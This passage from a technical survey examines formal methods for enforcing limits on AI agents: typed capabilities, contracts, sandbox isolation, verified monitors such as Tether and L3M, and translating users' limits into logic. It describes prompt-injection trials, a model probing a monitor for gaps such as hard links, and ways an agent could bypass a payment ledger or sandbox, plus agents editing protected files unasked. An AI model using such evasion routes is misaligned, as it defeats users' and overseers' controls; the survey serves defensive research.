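Safe mode also makes the compiler track missing values and changes to variables. Library developers can mark their own code as safe and skip these restrictions, but they then have to make sure that the code is safe. If the agent may start other programs, such as shell commands, the compiler's rules don't apply to those programs, so the operating system has to limit them.

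Researchers have machine-checked proofs that the type system underlying TACIT is sound. Odersky and colleagues say that safe mode would need a further proof.

### What the experiments found

To test for leaks, Odersky and colleagues gave agents a software project with a folder of passwords, a database and confidential documents. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 planted attacks, for 120 trials, and added 11 trials in which the user asked for the secrets in the prompt, sometimes posing as an administrator. Each agent did all 131 trials twice, once with the secrets wrapped and once with them in plain text. A trial counted as a leak if any secret appeared in the agent's output.

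| | Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrapped | Claude Sonnet 4.6, plain | MiniMax M2.5, wrapped | MiniMax M2.5, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks in 120 trials with planted attacks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Leaks in 11 requests for secrets | 0 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Ordinary tasks completed under attack | 99.2% | 83.3% | 90.0% | 88.3% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted all the planted attacks without help, so they show little difference between the two conditions. The difference is clearer for the requests for secrets, although there were only 11. The plain-text figures may also understate the exposure, because a hosted model receives any password it reads, even if it doesn't repeat it.

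The wrapper did not reduce the number of completed tasks. With plain text, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an attack, and Odersky and colleagues think this may explain its lower score.

TACIT was also tested on AgentDojo, the benchmark used for CaMeL. Two models were each tested against 963 attacks, and only one attack counted as successful. In that trial, the agent booked the right hotel but quoted reviews in which the attacker had recommended another. The benchmark counted this as a success because it searched for the other hotel's name.

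Odersky and colleagues describe TACIT's task completion as comparable to CaMeL's, but the results vary widely. With OpenAI's o4-mini, TACIT completed 52.9% of the office tasks and CaMeL 81.4%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT completed 64.3% of the travel tasks and CaMeL 1.4%. The CaMeL figures come from its developers' own tests.

A separate experiment measured what it costs an agent to write typed Scala instead of making ordinary tool calls. On the customer-service tasks of τ²-bench, averaged over ten runs, all three models did slightly better with Scala:

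| Model | Airline, tool calls | Airline, Scala | Retail, tool calls | Retail, Scala |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 43.8% | 45.2% | 53.3% | 57.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 58.4% | 61.0% | 75.1% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.8% | 58.6% | 74.6% | 75.5% |

At most 7.9% of the programs needed another attempt after a compiler error, and usually one or two attempts were enough. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software bugs, MiniMax M2.5 fixed 41.7% with Scala and 43.3% with ordinary tools. Those tasks depend more on files and shell commands, so they are closer to the work that file limits are meant for.

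### LACUNA: permissions for each step

*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same types to give each step of an agent's work its own permissions. A LACUNA program contains gaps, each with a task described in words and the type of result required. When the program reaches a gap, the model writes code to fill it, and the compiler checks that code as if a programmer had written it at that point. The code can therefore use only the values available there. If the report folder is available in one step but not in the next, the code for the next step can't write to it, even if the model has just read an attacker's instruction to do so.

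The compiler accepts or rejects all the code for a gap together. In one example, the code subtracts 50 from a balance of 100 and then returns text where the program needs a number. The compiler finds the mismatch before the subtraction runs, so the balance doesn't change. This protection covers only errors that the compiler can find. A folder check like TACIT's happens while the program runs, so a program could still write two files before the check stops it at a third path outside the folder.

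On τ²-bench with DeepSeek V4 Flash, LACUNA solved 76.0% of 392 tasks, compared with 90.0% for ordinary tool calling, a larger gap than the paper's phrase "on par" suggests. The compiler rejected 22.4% of the model's code for the retail tasks. On AgentDojo, LACUNA completed more user tasks than TACIT in seven of eight comparisons (two models in four domains each), but 8 of 1,898 attacks succeeded against LACUNA, compared with one against TACIT. Zhao and colleagues note that the types do not stop an attacker who gets the model to misuse a capability that its task needs.

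### Types compared with contracts

Capability types control which files a program can reach and where their contents can go. They do not describe what the program does to a file it may change:

| Limit | Capability types | Contract with a proof |
|---|---|---|
| Change files only in /work/report | yes, with a check of each path during the run | yes, with an accurate tool model |
| Keep a confidential file out of the report | yes, with the wrapper | only with a way to track data or compare runs |
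| `paid.txt` contains the total of the payments | no | yes |
| `paid.txt` has at most 10,000 characters | no | yes |
| Make at most three edits | no | yes, with a counter |
| Delete foo.txt and bar.txt and nothing else | no | yes, with a frame condition |

A program that pays 150 euros and writes "0" to the report has the right types, because "0" is text and the report folder accepts text. A contract can rule it out:

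```
content'(paid.txt) = the sum of the amounts in the pay calls, written as text
length(content'(paid.txt)) ≤ 10,000
edits(t) ≤ 3
```

A limit of three calls to `write` may protect less than the user expects. Each call can replace a whole file, so an agent could destroy three files and stay within the limit. A user who asks for a small correction probably wants to limit how much of the file changes. A contract could require, for example, that the old and new versions differ in at most one line.

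Contracts take more work to use. To prove the line about the total, the verifier needs the loop invariant that connects `total` to the payments, and someone has to describe precisely what the report should contain. Odersky and colleagues argue that such descriptions are often unavailable or impractical. Their compiler checks a typical program in under a second without any invariants. The shared library has about 1,000 lines, and each customer-service domain needed a few hundred more.

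Other kinds of types can express some of the missing limits. Affine types, described earlier for payments, could limit a program to three edits by giving it three permits that each allow one edit. *Refinement types* add a condition to an ordinary type, such as "text of at most 10,000 characters". Zhao and colleagues suggest them as a next step for LACUNA.

The library can also limit the size and number of edits at run time by having `write` measure the text and count its own calls. The compiler blocks every other way for the program to reach the file, so the library counts every edit. Odersky and colleagues leave such checks, including rate limits, to future work.

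## The sandbox and what has to be trusted

Like TACIT's count of edits, all the earlier guarantees cover only actions that go through the checked calls. If the agent can pay, send or write another way, the effect won't appear in any trace or ledger, but every proof will remain valid.

The condition is known as *complete mediation*: every access to a protected object passes through the check that governs it. The usual way to achieve it is a *sandbox*, an environment that restricts what the programs inside it can reach. A sandbox contract is short:

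```
for every effect e that the agent's processes have outside the sandbox:
    e comes from a call that the checker approved
```

A monitor can't enforce this line by examining the trace, because the trace doesn't contain the effects that violate it. Somebody has to establish that the line holds across the agent's whole environment, including channels nobody thought to list. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents under test had reached outside systems, which is evidence that isolation can fail through a channel nobody modelled.

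### What isolation has to guarantee

Ciliberto and colleagues state isolation as a separate assumption. By "the agent" they mean the model, the code that drives it and every process that either of them starts. The agent may affect the system only through requests that the Airlock chooses to run, which requires three things:

- Nothing else the agent does, whether through files, network connections, shared memory or messages to other processes, changes the world, the contract's records or the inner state of a running tool.
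- A tool receives only one input from the agent, fixed when the call starts. If `pay` read the amount from a file that the agent could edit, the agent could raise it during the call.
- What happens during a call depends on the world, the records, the tool and that input, but not on what the agent is computing in the meantime.

The sandbox is typically a container or a small virtual machine with no access to the Airlock's files, memory or credentials. It can connect over the network only to the company that hosts the model, and only if the contract allows it.

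Isolation also makes the tool models easier to justify. Someone can study `pay` with the agent's processes switched off and describe everything the bank and the merchants might do during a call. If isolation holds, that description remains complete no matter which agent is running. Otherwise, the model of `pay` would also have to include whatever a particular agent might do on its own.

The payment-ledger proof, which needs a reservation behind every charge, fails without isolation. Suppose the ledger holds 81 euros for Acme and 71 for Birch, and the cap is 200:

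| What the agent can reach | What the agent does | Total in the ledger | Most that can leave the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the Airlock | requests 61 for Dahl, and the Airlock refuses | 152 | 152 |
| The card number | pays Dahl 61 directly | 152 | 213 |
| The ledger | deletes Birch's entry, then requests 61 for Dahl | 142 | 213 |

The second row shows a charge made without a reservation. The ledger is still under the cap but no longer matches the account, so fidelity has failed. In the third row, the agent can even supply a valid proof for Dahl's payment, because 81 + 61 is only 142.

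A broader tool model does not solve the problem. If the model allows for a contract breach during every call, no call's obligation is true, and the Airlock refuses them all. A direct payment also leaves the records unchanged, so no description of how the records may change can account for it.

Strict isolation is not always necessary. Ciliberto and colleagues allow an agent to keep direct access to a service if the tool models cover everything the agent could do there and none of those actions can break the contract. Isolation restrains only the agent, so the account can still go over the cap if somebody else in the household has the card number.

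### Proving what the framework lets out

The software that carries out a model's tool calls, often called an agent framework, is ordinary code, so a verifier can analyze it. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) prove in Dafny that such a framework lets through only permitted actions, whatever the model does.

In the proof, the model is a method with no body. Slightly simplified, it looks like this:

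```
method {:extern} GetActionFromLLM(...) returns (action: Action)
```

The Dafny proof can assume only that the result has the type `Action`, which lists the kinds of action the framework offers. It therefore has to work for every value of that type, regardless of the model's training, prompt or intentions.

The proof connects an abstract state machine, which specifies what may cross the boundary, to a more detailed one, which describes how the framework handles each action. Dafny checks that every step of the detailed machine matches a step of the abstract one for the same action, a relation called *refinement*. If the abstract machine never emits a forbidden event, the detailed one doesn't either. A refused action counts as a step with no outside effect. Dafny's compiler then turns the verified source into Python.

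Moon and Varshney applied this to PocketFlow, a minimalist framework, with an interface of four kinds of action. They proved that it permits:

- reads only below a configured workspace folder
- calls only to tools on an allowlist
- steps only up to a fixed number.

They believe this is the first proof of its kind for an agent framework. But the PocketFlow policy is much weaker than the user's five limits. If `pay` is on the allowlist, it does not limit the amount. The method allows policies that depend on arguments and on the state so far, so a spending cap should be possible.

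Language models wrote the specifications and proofs. In four runs on two example agents, Dafny accepted every final proof, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through the program. Each run used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens.

A model that can read the code may write a specification that only describes what the code does, so the researchers withheld the code from the step that writes the safety property. They also checked that each specification passed Dafny's type checks and that the proof failed both when they removed its substance and when they introduced a plausible error.

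These tests missed one serious fault. One of the example agents retrieves documents, but the template for safety properties had no field for its main operations. When the researchers gave the model access to the code for comparison, it left the corresponding field empty. A rule about every item in an empty list is always true, so the specification passed all three tests and protected nothing. Without access to the code, the model recorded the operations under an existing field name, and the rule applied to them. Moon and Varshney suggest also checking that each rule applies to something that can occur.

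The guarantee depends on every effect passing through the interface, a property called complete mediation or effect exclusivity. It does not cover direct Python calls, network access outside the interface, concurrency, timing, kernel flaws, hardware faults or the content of an action, such as whether a message is truthful. A broad interface also weakens the guarantee. If a permitted action is "run this shell command", the proof establishes little more than that the agent may run shell commands.

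### Running a shell command before deciding on it

Coding agents often need a shell, and the text of a command may reveal little about its effects. For instance, `python make_report.py` could read or overwrite almost anything. Running the command would show what it does, but it may cause damage in the process.

Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, describe a system from Google and Google DeepMind that runs the command where its file changes can still be thrown away:

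1. Tether places a disposable layer over the file system. The command can read the real files, but its changes go into the layer.
2. Tether records the command's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system to open a file, start another program or use the network. A local proxy holds each outgoing network request.
3. From these records, Tether infers a sequence of abstract actions, such as "read", "copy" and "upload". There are eleven kinds.
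4. A monitor written in Lean checks each action against the policy, taking earlier actions into account.
5. If the policy permits everything, Tether commits the changes to the real disk. Otherwise, it discards the layer.

Suppose `make_report.py` reads the three invoices, writes `paid.txt` and then overwrites `/work/payroll.csv`. If the policy protects the payroll file, Tether discards both changes, and the real payroll file stays as it was.

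Network requests can't wait until the command finishes, because the command may need the reply to continue. The proxy releases or drops each request according to what the command has done so far. If it releases a payment and the script then breaks a file rule, Tether can discard the script's files, including any record of the payment, but cannot recall the money. Tether's policies compare labels and lists but don't add up amounts, so they can't express the 200-euro cap. An agent that needs both a shell and a bank account is safer making payments through a separate tool with its own ledger.

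System calls show which files a process opened, but not which bytes it used. Tether therefore assumes that if a process reads one file and later writes another, the second may contain data from the first. This avoids missed flows but causes false alarms. For example, a text search across the whole disk opens secret files, and Tether then treats the agent as having read them.

Sistla and colleagues proved seven properties of their 24-rule policy in Lean, for action sequences of any length. One is that data labeled secret never enters the agent's context if none was there at the start. The proofs cover abstract actions but not the step from system calls to those actions. The researchers tested that step by generating chains of file operations, carrying them out in many different ways, and comparing Tether's decisions with the correct ones.

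The researchers also had Gemini 3.8 Flash try to get past the monitor on ten tasks. Its success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions of Tether as they fixed the gaps they found. One gap involved hard links, which give a file a second name. The policy proofs could not have revealed it, because they assume that the list of actions is complete.

### What Tether's 100% covers

The main evaluation replayed agent runs from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest for system administration and LinuxArena for software engineering. The researchers compared Tether with Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews each command. They tested Auto Mode with its default rules and again with Tether's policy in its instructions.

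| | In-scope attacks blocked | Harmless runs blocked, MonitoringBenchHonest | Harmless runs blocked, LinuxArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 (100%) | 2.3% | 5.0% |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 35.3% | 5.7% |
| Auto Mode with Tether's policy | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 14.7% | 1.7% |

Tether blocked 74 harmless runs. In 50 of them, the agent had edited a protected file without being asked to, and many users would want to know about that. Another 17 involved reading secret or sensitive files, as in the text search, and 7 involved undeclared external hosts.

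A run was in scope only if all its actions took place in the foreground and Tether could capture each one and had a model of what it meant. This excluded background processes, database operations, and harm in the content of a permitted action, such as bad code in a file the agent was supposed to edit. The researchers also left out runs they couldn't replay, some because they couldn't imitate an outside service.

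Of the remaining runs that Sistla and colleagues could replay, 28.2% on MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% on LinuxArena required a judgment about content, which they believe no formal monitor can make. A stricter policy that forbids background processes and database access would intercept another 36.3% and 71.5%, respectively. It would also block legitimate work, since many ordinary programs use a database.

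The 100% therefore applies only to attacks in which Tether can observe and interpret every step. Even within that scope, the figures may be somewhat favorable. The researchers refined the policy using benchmark runs, so it may block more harmless work on unfamiliar tasks. The recorded agents also couldn't change their approach after a refusal, although the agent in the smaller Gemini test could.

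### The trusted base, layer by layer

Even with perfect isolation, a guarantee depends on the software, services and people beneath and around the checker behaving as assumed. Together they make up the *trusted base*.

| Layer | What it must do | Has anyone verified it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | carry out instructions correctly | proofs about software usually assume this |
| Operating-system kernel | keep the agent away from the checker's files, memory and credentials | yes for seL4, no for Linux |
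| Compiler and runtime | run the program that the proof is about | for some compilers, but the systems here trust those of Dafny and Lean |
| Proof checker | accept only valid proofs | yes for one Rocq checker, under stated assumptions |
| Enforcement software | check every call and run exactly what it checked | in part |
| Tool models | include everything a tool can do | mostly by testing |
| Outside services | keep their promises about limits, keys and recipients | rarely in a way the user can inspect |

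seL4 is a small kernel with a machine-checked proof that its C code follows its specification. The proof excludes hardware faults, as Moon and Varshney point out. Tether runs on Linux, which has no such proof. They also mention Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel that let a program gain extra privileges and remained there for nearly a decade. If an agent takes control of the kernel, it can bypass any checker that runs on it.

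The proof checker is easier to trust, because it is small and has a precise task. Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, has a checker written and verified in Rocq. Its correctness proof covers a formal calculus underlying Rocq, and assumes among other things that every computation in this calculus terminates. Alternatively, several independent checkers can examine the same proof. Ciliberto and colleagues note that if all of them must accept it, only one has to be sound. Recent versions of Lean can run several checkers in this way.

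For the enforcement software, the most detailed account comes from Amazon. Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026), in *L3M*, present an agent runtime written in Lean. Besides the person who grants the first permissions, they trust:

- Lean's proof checker and compiler
- six small C files that make the system calls
- the Linux kernel and four standard programs, including Git
- a fixed list of certificate authorities, which vouch for the identity of websites
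- the model provider's interface
- the settings and the record of permissions that the runtime keeps.

L3M also proves that an agent can't delegate more authority than it has to another agent it starts, and that the model calls available to all its descendants stay within the first agent's budget. The budget theorem covers a single round of lending, and later loans and returns would need a further proof.

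Each main theorem also has a label, computed from its proof, that shows what the theorem depends on. For example, the theorem that L3M can restore an edited file includes the explicit assumption that Git's storage returns the same bytes it received.

The theorems concern individual checks. Eisenach and colleagues argue, but do not prove, that the checks work together, and they claim no safety theorem for a whole session. They also have no proof that malicious Lean code can't affect the computer while L3M loads it. If the user grants access to an unsandboxed shell, the argument does not cover it.

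Tool models and outside services are the hardest layers to support because other people partly control their behavior. Ciliberto and colleagues note that specifications and interactions with external components are known sources of failure even in verified systems. They propose that the parties record whether they will prove each assumption, make somebody responsible for it, reduce the risk through tests or monitoring, or accept the risk.

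For the payment ledger, these assumptions include the reservation discipline and the service condition. If the provider changes its access rules, the written record shows which contracts relied on the old rules and need another review.

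## From a user's sentence to a formal contract

A verifier checks a program against a formula, not the sentence it came from. If somebody mistranslates the user's limit, the verifier will prove programs correct against the wrong limit, and the user can lose money even when every layer of the trusted base works correctly.

### One sentence, many contracts

Suppose a user asks her agent to buy an office chair and adds, "Don't spend more than 200 on this." Before anyone can write a formula, at least five questions need answers:

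| Question | One answer | Another answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which currency? | euros, which she uses | dollars, which the shop uses |
| Do delivery and fees count? | no, only the chair's price | yes, everything the shop charges |
| Over what period? | what she pays today | later instalments too |
| Does a refund free up money? | no | yes |
| What is "this"? | the chair | the whole home office she is setting up |

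If each question has two possible answers, there are 32 possible contracts. The user may never notice the difference between them, because a 90-euro chair with free delivery, paid in full and bought on its own, satisfies them all.

The differences appear in less simple cases. Suppose that only the questions about delivery and refunds are still open. For the i-th order, let price(i) be the listed price, charged(i) everything the shop charges, and refunded(i) the money that has come back. Two of the possible contracts are:

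```
reading A:  the sum of price(i) is at most 200
reading B:  the sum of charged(i) - refunded(i) is at most 200
```

The agent might write either of these programs:

```
program 1:  order the chair for 190, with delivery for 25

program 2:  order the chair for 150, with free delivery
            if it does not fit:
                return it and wait for the refund of 150
                order the chair for 180, with free delivery
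```

| | Reading A | Reading B |
|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | accepts (190) | rejects (215) |
| Program 2 | rejects (up to 330) | accepts (never above 180) |

Neither reading is more cautious in every case. A formalizer could impose both, but that would block two purchases the user might have been happy with.

Researchers call the automatic translation of ordinary language into logic *autoformalization*. The survey *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) separates choosing the vocabulary from writing the formula, because each introduces its own errors. If the vocabulary for the chair contains `price` but not `charged` or `refunded`, no formula can express reading B.

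### VeriGuard: asking before writing

VeriGuard, which Google researchers published in October 2025, tries to settle such questions early. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, describe four steps:

1. A language model writes a policy function, which is Python code that decides whether an action may run. A second component, also based on a language model, writes the function's preconditions and postconditions. Both work from the user's request and a description of the agent.
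2. A validator looks for ambiguities and hidden assumptions and turns them into questions for the user. If nobody is available to answer, the software picks the most plausible interpretation.
3. The system generates tests and revises the function until it passes them.
4. Nagini, a verifier for Python, tries to prove that the function meets its postconditions whenever its preconditions hold. If the proof fails, the error goes back to the model.

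In the chair example, the second step is the only good time to ask the user about delivery and refunds. If the software chooses an interpretation without asking, the last two steps can succeed whichever one it picks.

At runtime, VeriGuard calls the policy function before each action. A language model fills in the function's arguments from the agent's data, and the proof doesn't guarantee that those arguments are accurate. If the model misreads a price of 190 euros as 19, a correct function can still approve a purchase that exceeds the user's spending cap.

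VeriGuard reduced the average success rate of attacks in Agent Security Bench, a collection of attacks on agents, to zero from between 50% and 64%, depending on the model. A simpler guardrail, which asked a language model whether each action complied, also stopped every attack, but agents completed more of their tasks with VeriGuard, for example 63.3% instead of 40.2% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the researchers added VeriGuard's components one at a time, attack success reached zero before they added formal verification, so these results don't show what the proof adds. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the user checking by hand that the constraints match her intent.

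### NOMOS: rules that block their own solution

Companies usually have written policies for their agents to follow. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, October 2026) compiles such a policy into a gate that checks each tool call without a language model. The compilation has four passes. The first splits the policy into clauses. In the second, a language model proposes rules for each clause five times. The third repairs or rejects faulty proposals and keeps those that most of the five attempts share. The fourth writes out the finished rules.

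The model can't write arbitrary formulas. For the τ²-bench policies, it chooses from 34 conditions that people prepared, and it can only propose blocking certain tools when a condition holds. In an earlier version with free wording, some rules were inverted and blocked exactly the permitted case. This error disappeared with the fixed conditions.

One of the remaining errors involved the retail policy, which requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the beginning of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two that look up customers by email or by name and postcode. Only those two tools can authenticate a customer, so the agent could not have served anyone. NOMOS detects this error using a table that lists which tools can make each condition true, and it exempts the two lookup tools from the rule.

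Simple checks of this kind found structural faults in 37% of the proposed airline rules and 13% of the retail rules:

| Fault | Airline (79 proposals) | Retail (53 proposals) |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the tool that would satisfy the rule | 0 | 4 |
| Demands confirmation even for looking something up | 5 | 0 |
| Depends on an argument that the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
| Needs a tool that doesn't exist in this setting | 5 | 0 |
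| Covers all tools and can't be narrowed | 11 | 2 |
| Total | 29 | 7 |

After removing duplicates and rules that appeared in too few attempts, NOMOS had 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules. The compilations used a fairly small model, but a frontier model made two of the same kinds of error. The checks also examine one rule at a time, so they miss pairs of rules that each block the tool the other needs.

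A rule can pass all of these checks and still reverse the policy. A telecom policy told the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The compiled rule blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue, the only time the policy allowed them. Yu and colleagues found the fault by replaying the rules over recordings of an unprotected agent. In runs that had ended successfully, the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. This method needs recordings of the same kind of task, which a user with a new request won't have.

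On τ²-bench, NOMOS reduced the share of state-changing calls that broke the airline policy from 66.3% to 2.6%, and the retail policy from 30.8% to 6.9%. A separate checker counted the violations, so a badly compiled rule could worsen the result. This makes the test more informative than the Soteria evaluation, which counted violations of the enforced rules. With NOMOS, the airline agent also made fewer state-changing calls (116 instead of 353).

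Repairing a rule can make it too strict. On AgentDojo's office-chat tasks, one compiled rule never took effect because it checked an argument that the tool didn't have. NOMOS replaced the rule's condition with a broader one that worked. Successful attacks fell from 15 of 105 cases to none, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed also fell, from 57.1% to 14.3%.

### How much work people still do

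For Soteria, a language model drafted the rules, and people then checked each policy clause by clause to make sure that every enforceable rule about changes had at least one formula. According to He and colleagues, this took a few hours per domain, mostly spent reading the policy and checking the model's output. They ended up with 24 formulas for the airline, 33 for the shop and 41 for Toolathlon.

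While auditing the experimental results, He and colleagues found wrong and missing rules that the first review had not caught, and they corrected the set. They had results from 207 tasks to learn from, whereas a user who sets a limit for one purchase has none.

Some of the final rules are also weaker than they sound. One requires email recipients to contain "@", which can catch a mistyped address but not an attacker's. The airline policy lets customers cancel a business-class booking, and in one run without protection the agent upgraded a booking to business class and then cancelled it. A formula that checks only the cabin class at cancellation would allow this.

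Translations can also be too strict. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, translated an 88-rule policy for a medical-records agent into Cedar. Earlier researchers had coded only 23 of the rules by hand. When Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs of ordinary tasks, the Cedar policies blocked 94% to 100% of the runs that tried to change a record. They interpret this as wider coverage of the policy. It could equally mean that the policies left the agent hardly able to do its job, since the two rules that fired most often require it to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before every change. The study measured coverage rather than completed work, so it can't show which explanation is right.

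### How accurate the translations are

Most policies have no correct formula to compare a translation with, so researchers can't easily measure how often translations are right. They measure substitutes instead, which can make the translations seem more accurate than they are.

Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, a commercial service, translates a policy into logic and tests whether a chatbot's answers follow from it. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues (first published November 2025), reports a "soundness" of 99.4%. This is the share of all decisions that were not wrong approvals, so a checker that approved nothing would score 100%. In 1,689 decisions, the service approved 179 answers, of which 10 (5.6%) were wrongly approved. It recognized only 14.9% of the valid answers.

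These figures come from translations that nobody had reviewed. The researchers also spent several hours correcting the translation of one airline's refund policy. On 62 test cases, wrong approvals fell from two to none, and the share of valid answers that the service recognized rose from 25% to 45.5%. Some of the problems were in the policy itself, which offered a refund for a delay of at least five hours without making clear whether passengers who flew anyway could claim it. Only the airline knows which it intended, so a model translating the policy would have to guess.

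Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, test the translation more directly. A model translates a rule into logic, then back into English, then into logic again, and a solver checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. They were equivalent for 45% to 66% of 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, depending on the model and the body of law. The best repair method raised this to between 85% and 95%. A mismatch doesn't prove that the first formula was wrong, since any of the three translations may have changed the meaning.

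Agreement between the two formulas doesn't prove that they are right either. If the first translation drops a condition, the English version will lack it too, and so will the second formula. A separate language model, itself imperfect, judged that about 16% of the rules with matching formulas had still changed in meaning.

The rules that no repair fixed involved concepts missing from the vocabulary, nested combinations of "and" and "or", exceptions, and thresholds that depend on another quantity. People's limits often contain the last two, as in "at most 200, unless it comes with a warranty, then 250".

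FORGE, one of the runtime monitors mentioned earlier, uses a related check. According to *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), a model describes each rule in English without seeing the original clause, and the system then compares the description with the clause. Hiding the clause matters because a model that has read it may describe what the rule was supposed to mean instead of what it actually means.

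### Finding a wrong contract

Some mistakes leave traces that a solver can find without knowing what the user wanted:

```
contradiction:        no run both obeys the contract and completes the task
vacuity:              every possible run obeys the rule
A allows more than B: some run obeys A but not B
```

The contradiction check has to include the task. A check of the limits alone will nearly always pass, because a program that does nothing obeys most limits. With the task included, the check would have shown that the cap in the invoice example is too low to pay all three invoices. The software could then have prompted the user to choose which firm to leave out before the agent paid anyone.

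Contradictions between rules often point to a forgotten exception. The airline's refund policy rules out refunds for passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, but later allows refunds in special circumstances such as denied boarding. The automatic translation kept both as rules without exceptions. When An and colleagues tested the case of a passenger who was denied boarding, the solver reported that the situation was impossible and identified the two conflicting rules.

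A vacuous rule has the opposite fault. Suppose the chair contract limits spending only when the currency is "euro", but the shop's tool always reports "EUR". The rule never applies, so every program satisfies it, including one that spends 5,000 euros. A solver can detect this if the tool model lists the possible currency codes. The empty-list specification that Moon and Varshney's tests missed was vacuous in the same way.

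Comparing two policies is useful when somebody rewrites one. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) announced a verifier in August for policies in the Common Expression Language (CEL), a small language for conditions. In one example, a rule allows connections on ports 80 and 443 in production systems only. An agent shortens it:

```
original:   (is_prod && port == 80) || (is_prod && port == 443)
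shortened:  is_prod && port == 80 || port == 443
```

CEL evaluates "and" before "or", so the shortened rule allows port 443 everywhere. The verifier uses Z3 to search for an input on which the rules differ, and returns port 443 outside production.

The verifier can also check a policy against a statement that must always hold. Another example policy is meant to keep privileged software out of production unless an administrator requests it or somebody has approved it. Its first line allows such software without checking either condition, and the verifier returns a request that the policy wrongly allows.

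The claim that every violation the tool reports is real comes from Google itself. The tool returns "inconclusive" if a possible violation depends on a custom function it has no model of, and it searches nested data only to a set depth. "Verified" means only that the policy matches the other policy or the statement it was compared with, so a faithful rewrite of a rule with the wrong ports can be verified even though it has the same wrong ports.

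### When one model writes both sides

Suppose the user wants a chair, a desk and a lamp, and says again that she doesn't want to spend more than 200 on this. A model takes "this" to mean each item, and writes both the contract and the program on that basis:

```
contract:  every amount(i) is at most 200
program:   for each item on the list:
               if its price is at most 200, buy it
```

The proof succeeds, and the agent buys a chair for 180, a desk for 190 and a lamp for 60, a total of 430. The model made the same mistake in both the program and the contract, so the verifier found no mismatch between them. VeriGuard runs this risk because the components that write its code and its constraints start from the same inputs.

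If a second author writes the contract without seeing the program, a misreading by one of them can show up as a failed proof. This helps more when the two authors tend to make different mistakes. Amrollahi and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. When GPT-5.2 had to find the faulty step in its own translations, it nearly always picked the first step. When Claude Opus 4.6 made the diagnosis instead, with GPT-5.2 still doing the translations and repairs, agreement between the formulas rose from 82.7% to 90.7% for the traffic rules and from 77.9% to 94.7% for the wildlife rules. But two models may well share the reading most common in their training texts, and if the sentence is ambiguous, the user may have meant something else.

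Templates go further, because people settle the questions in advance. A template for a spending cap might be:

```
Everything charged for [items], including delivery and fees,
stays within [amount] [currency] until [date].
Refunds [do / do not] free up money.
```

The model only fills in the blanks, and ordinary software turns the result into a formula that somebody has already tested. The model can still fill in a wrong value, but the user can see it. The limits in AP2 mandates work in much the same way.

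However, a template covers only what its designers thought of. *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) contrasts templates, which are reliable but can express less, with neural translation, which is fluent but comes without guarantees. In its own system, a model translates the text into an intermediate form, which software then converts into logic while preserving its structure. NOMOS's fixed conditions are a similar compromise. Its checks can't establish that a prepared condition means the same as the clause it is matched with, so whoever prepares the conditions takes on part of the translation problem.

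Spending caps, recipient lists and folder limits are common enough to justify writing careful templates for them. Free translation makes more sense for less common limits, but the result needs more review.

### Can users check the result?

Most people can't review a formula, but they can judge an example. For readings A and B of the chair sentence, a solver that looks for a run allowed by one and forbidden by the other will find cases like the two programs. Software can put them to the user as two questions:

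| A chair for 190 plus 25 for delivery? | Return a chair for 150, then buy one for 180? | Contract |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | count prices only, ignore refunds (reading A) |
| no | yes | count all charges, subtract refunds (reading B) |
| no | no | count all charges, ignore refunds |
| yes | yes | count prices only, subtract refunds |

Two yes-or-no answers are enough to choose among four contracts. The examples must be cases where the readings of the user's sentence differ, because a chair for 90 euros would get a "yes" under all of them. Amazon's service also uses a solver to generate test cases, each with the result that the policy model implies. If a person who knows the policy disagrees with a result, the policy model must be wrong.

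Software can also describe the contract in words, but the description has to be accurate. Amazon's service builds its English sentences from fixed patterns such as "if ... then ..." instead of using a language model, which could add invented details. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, found that language models explain access policies fluently but are not precise enough about what those policies permit. Their tool first calculates the set of permitted requests and uses a model only to simplify the description. In a user study, it raised people's accuracy in reviewing policy changes from 39% to 93% on the hardest part of the task.

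That study concerned cloud access policies, which administrators normally manage. There is little comparable evidence about people who set spending caps or recipient lists for their own agents, including whether they would notice that a summary leaves out delivery charges. Users can answer questions about two example chair purchases in a few seconds, but if an agent asks twenty questions before every errand, they will probably click "Allow" without reading, as they do with other permission requests.

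## Limits that are hard to state

Some limits stay difficult even after the user has explained exactly what she means. There are three possible reasons:

- Nobody can write a formula that everyone concerned would accept, because the limit calls for judgement.
- Somebody can write the formula, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether the program obeys it.
- A verifier can prove the formula about the records, but the records don't settle the fact the user cares about.

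A checker can usually enforce a similar limit instead, at the cost of part of what the user wanted.

| What the user says | Main obstacle | Usual substitute |
|---|---|---|
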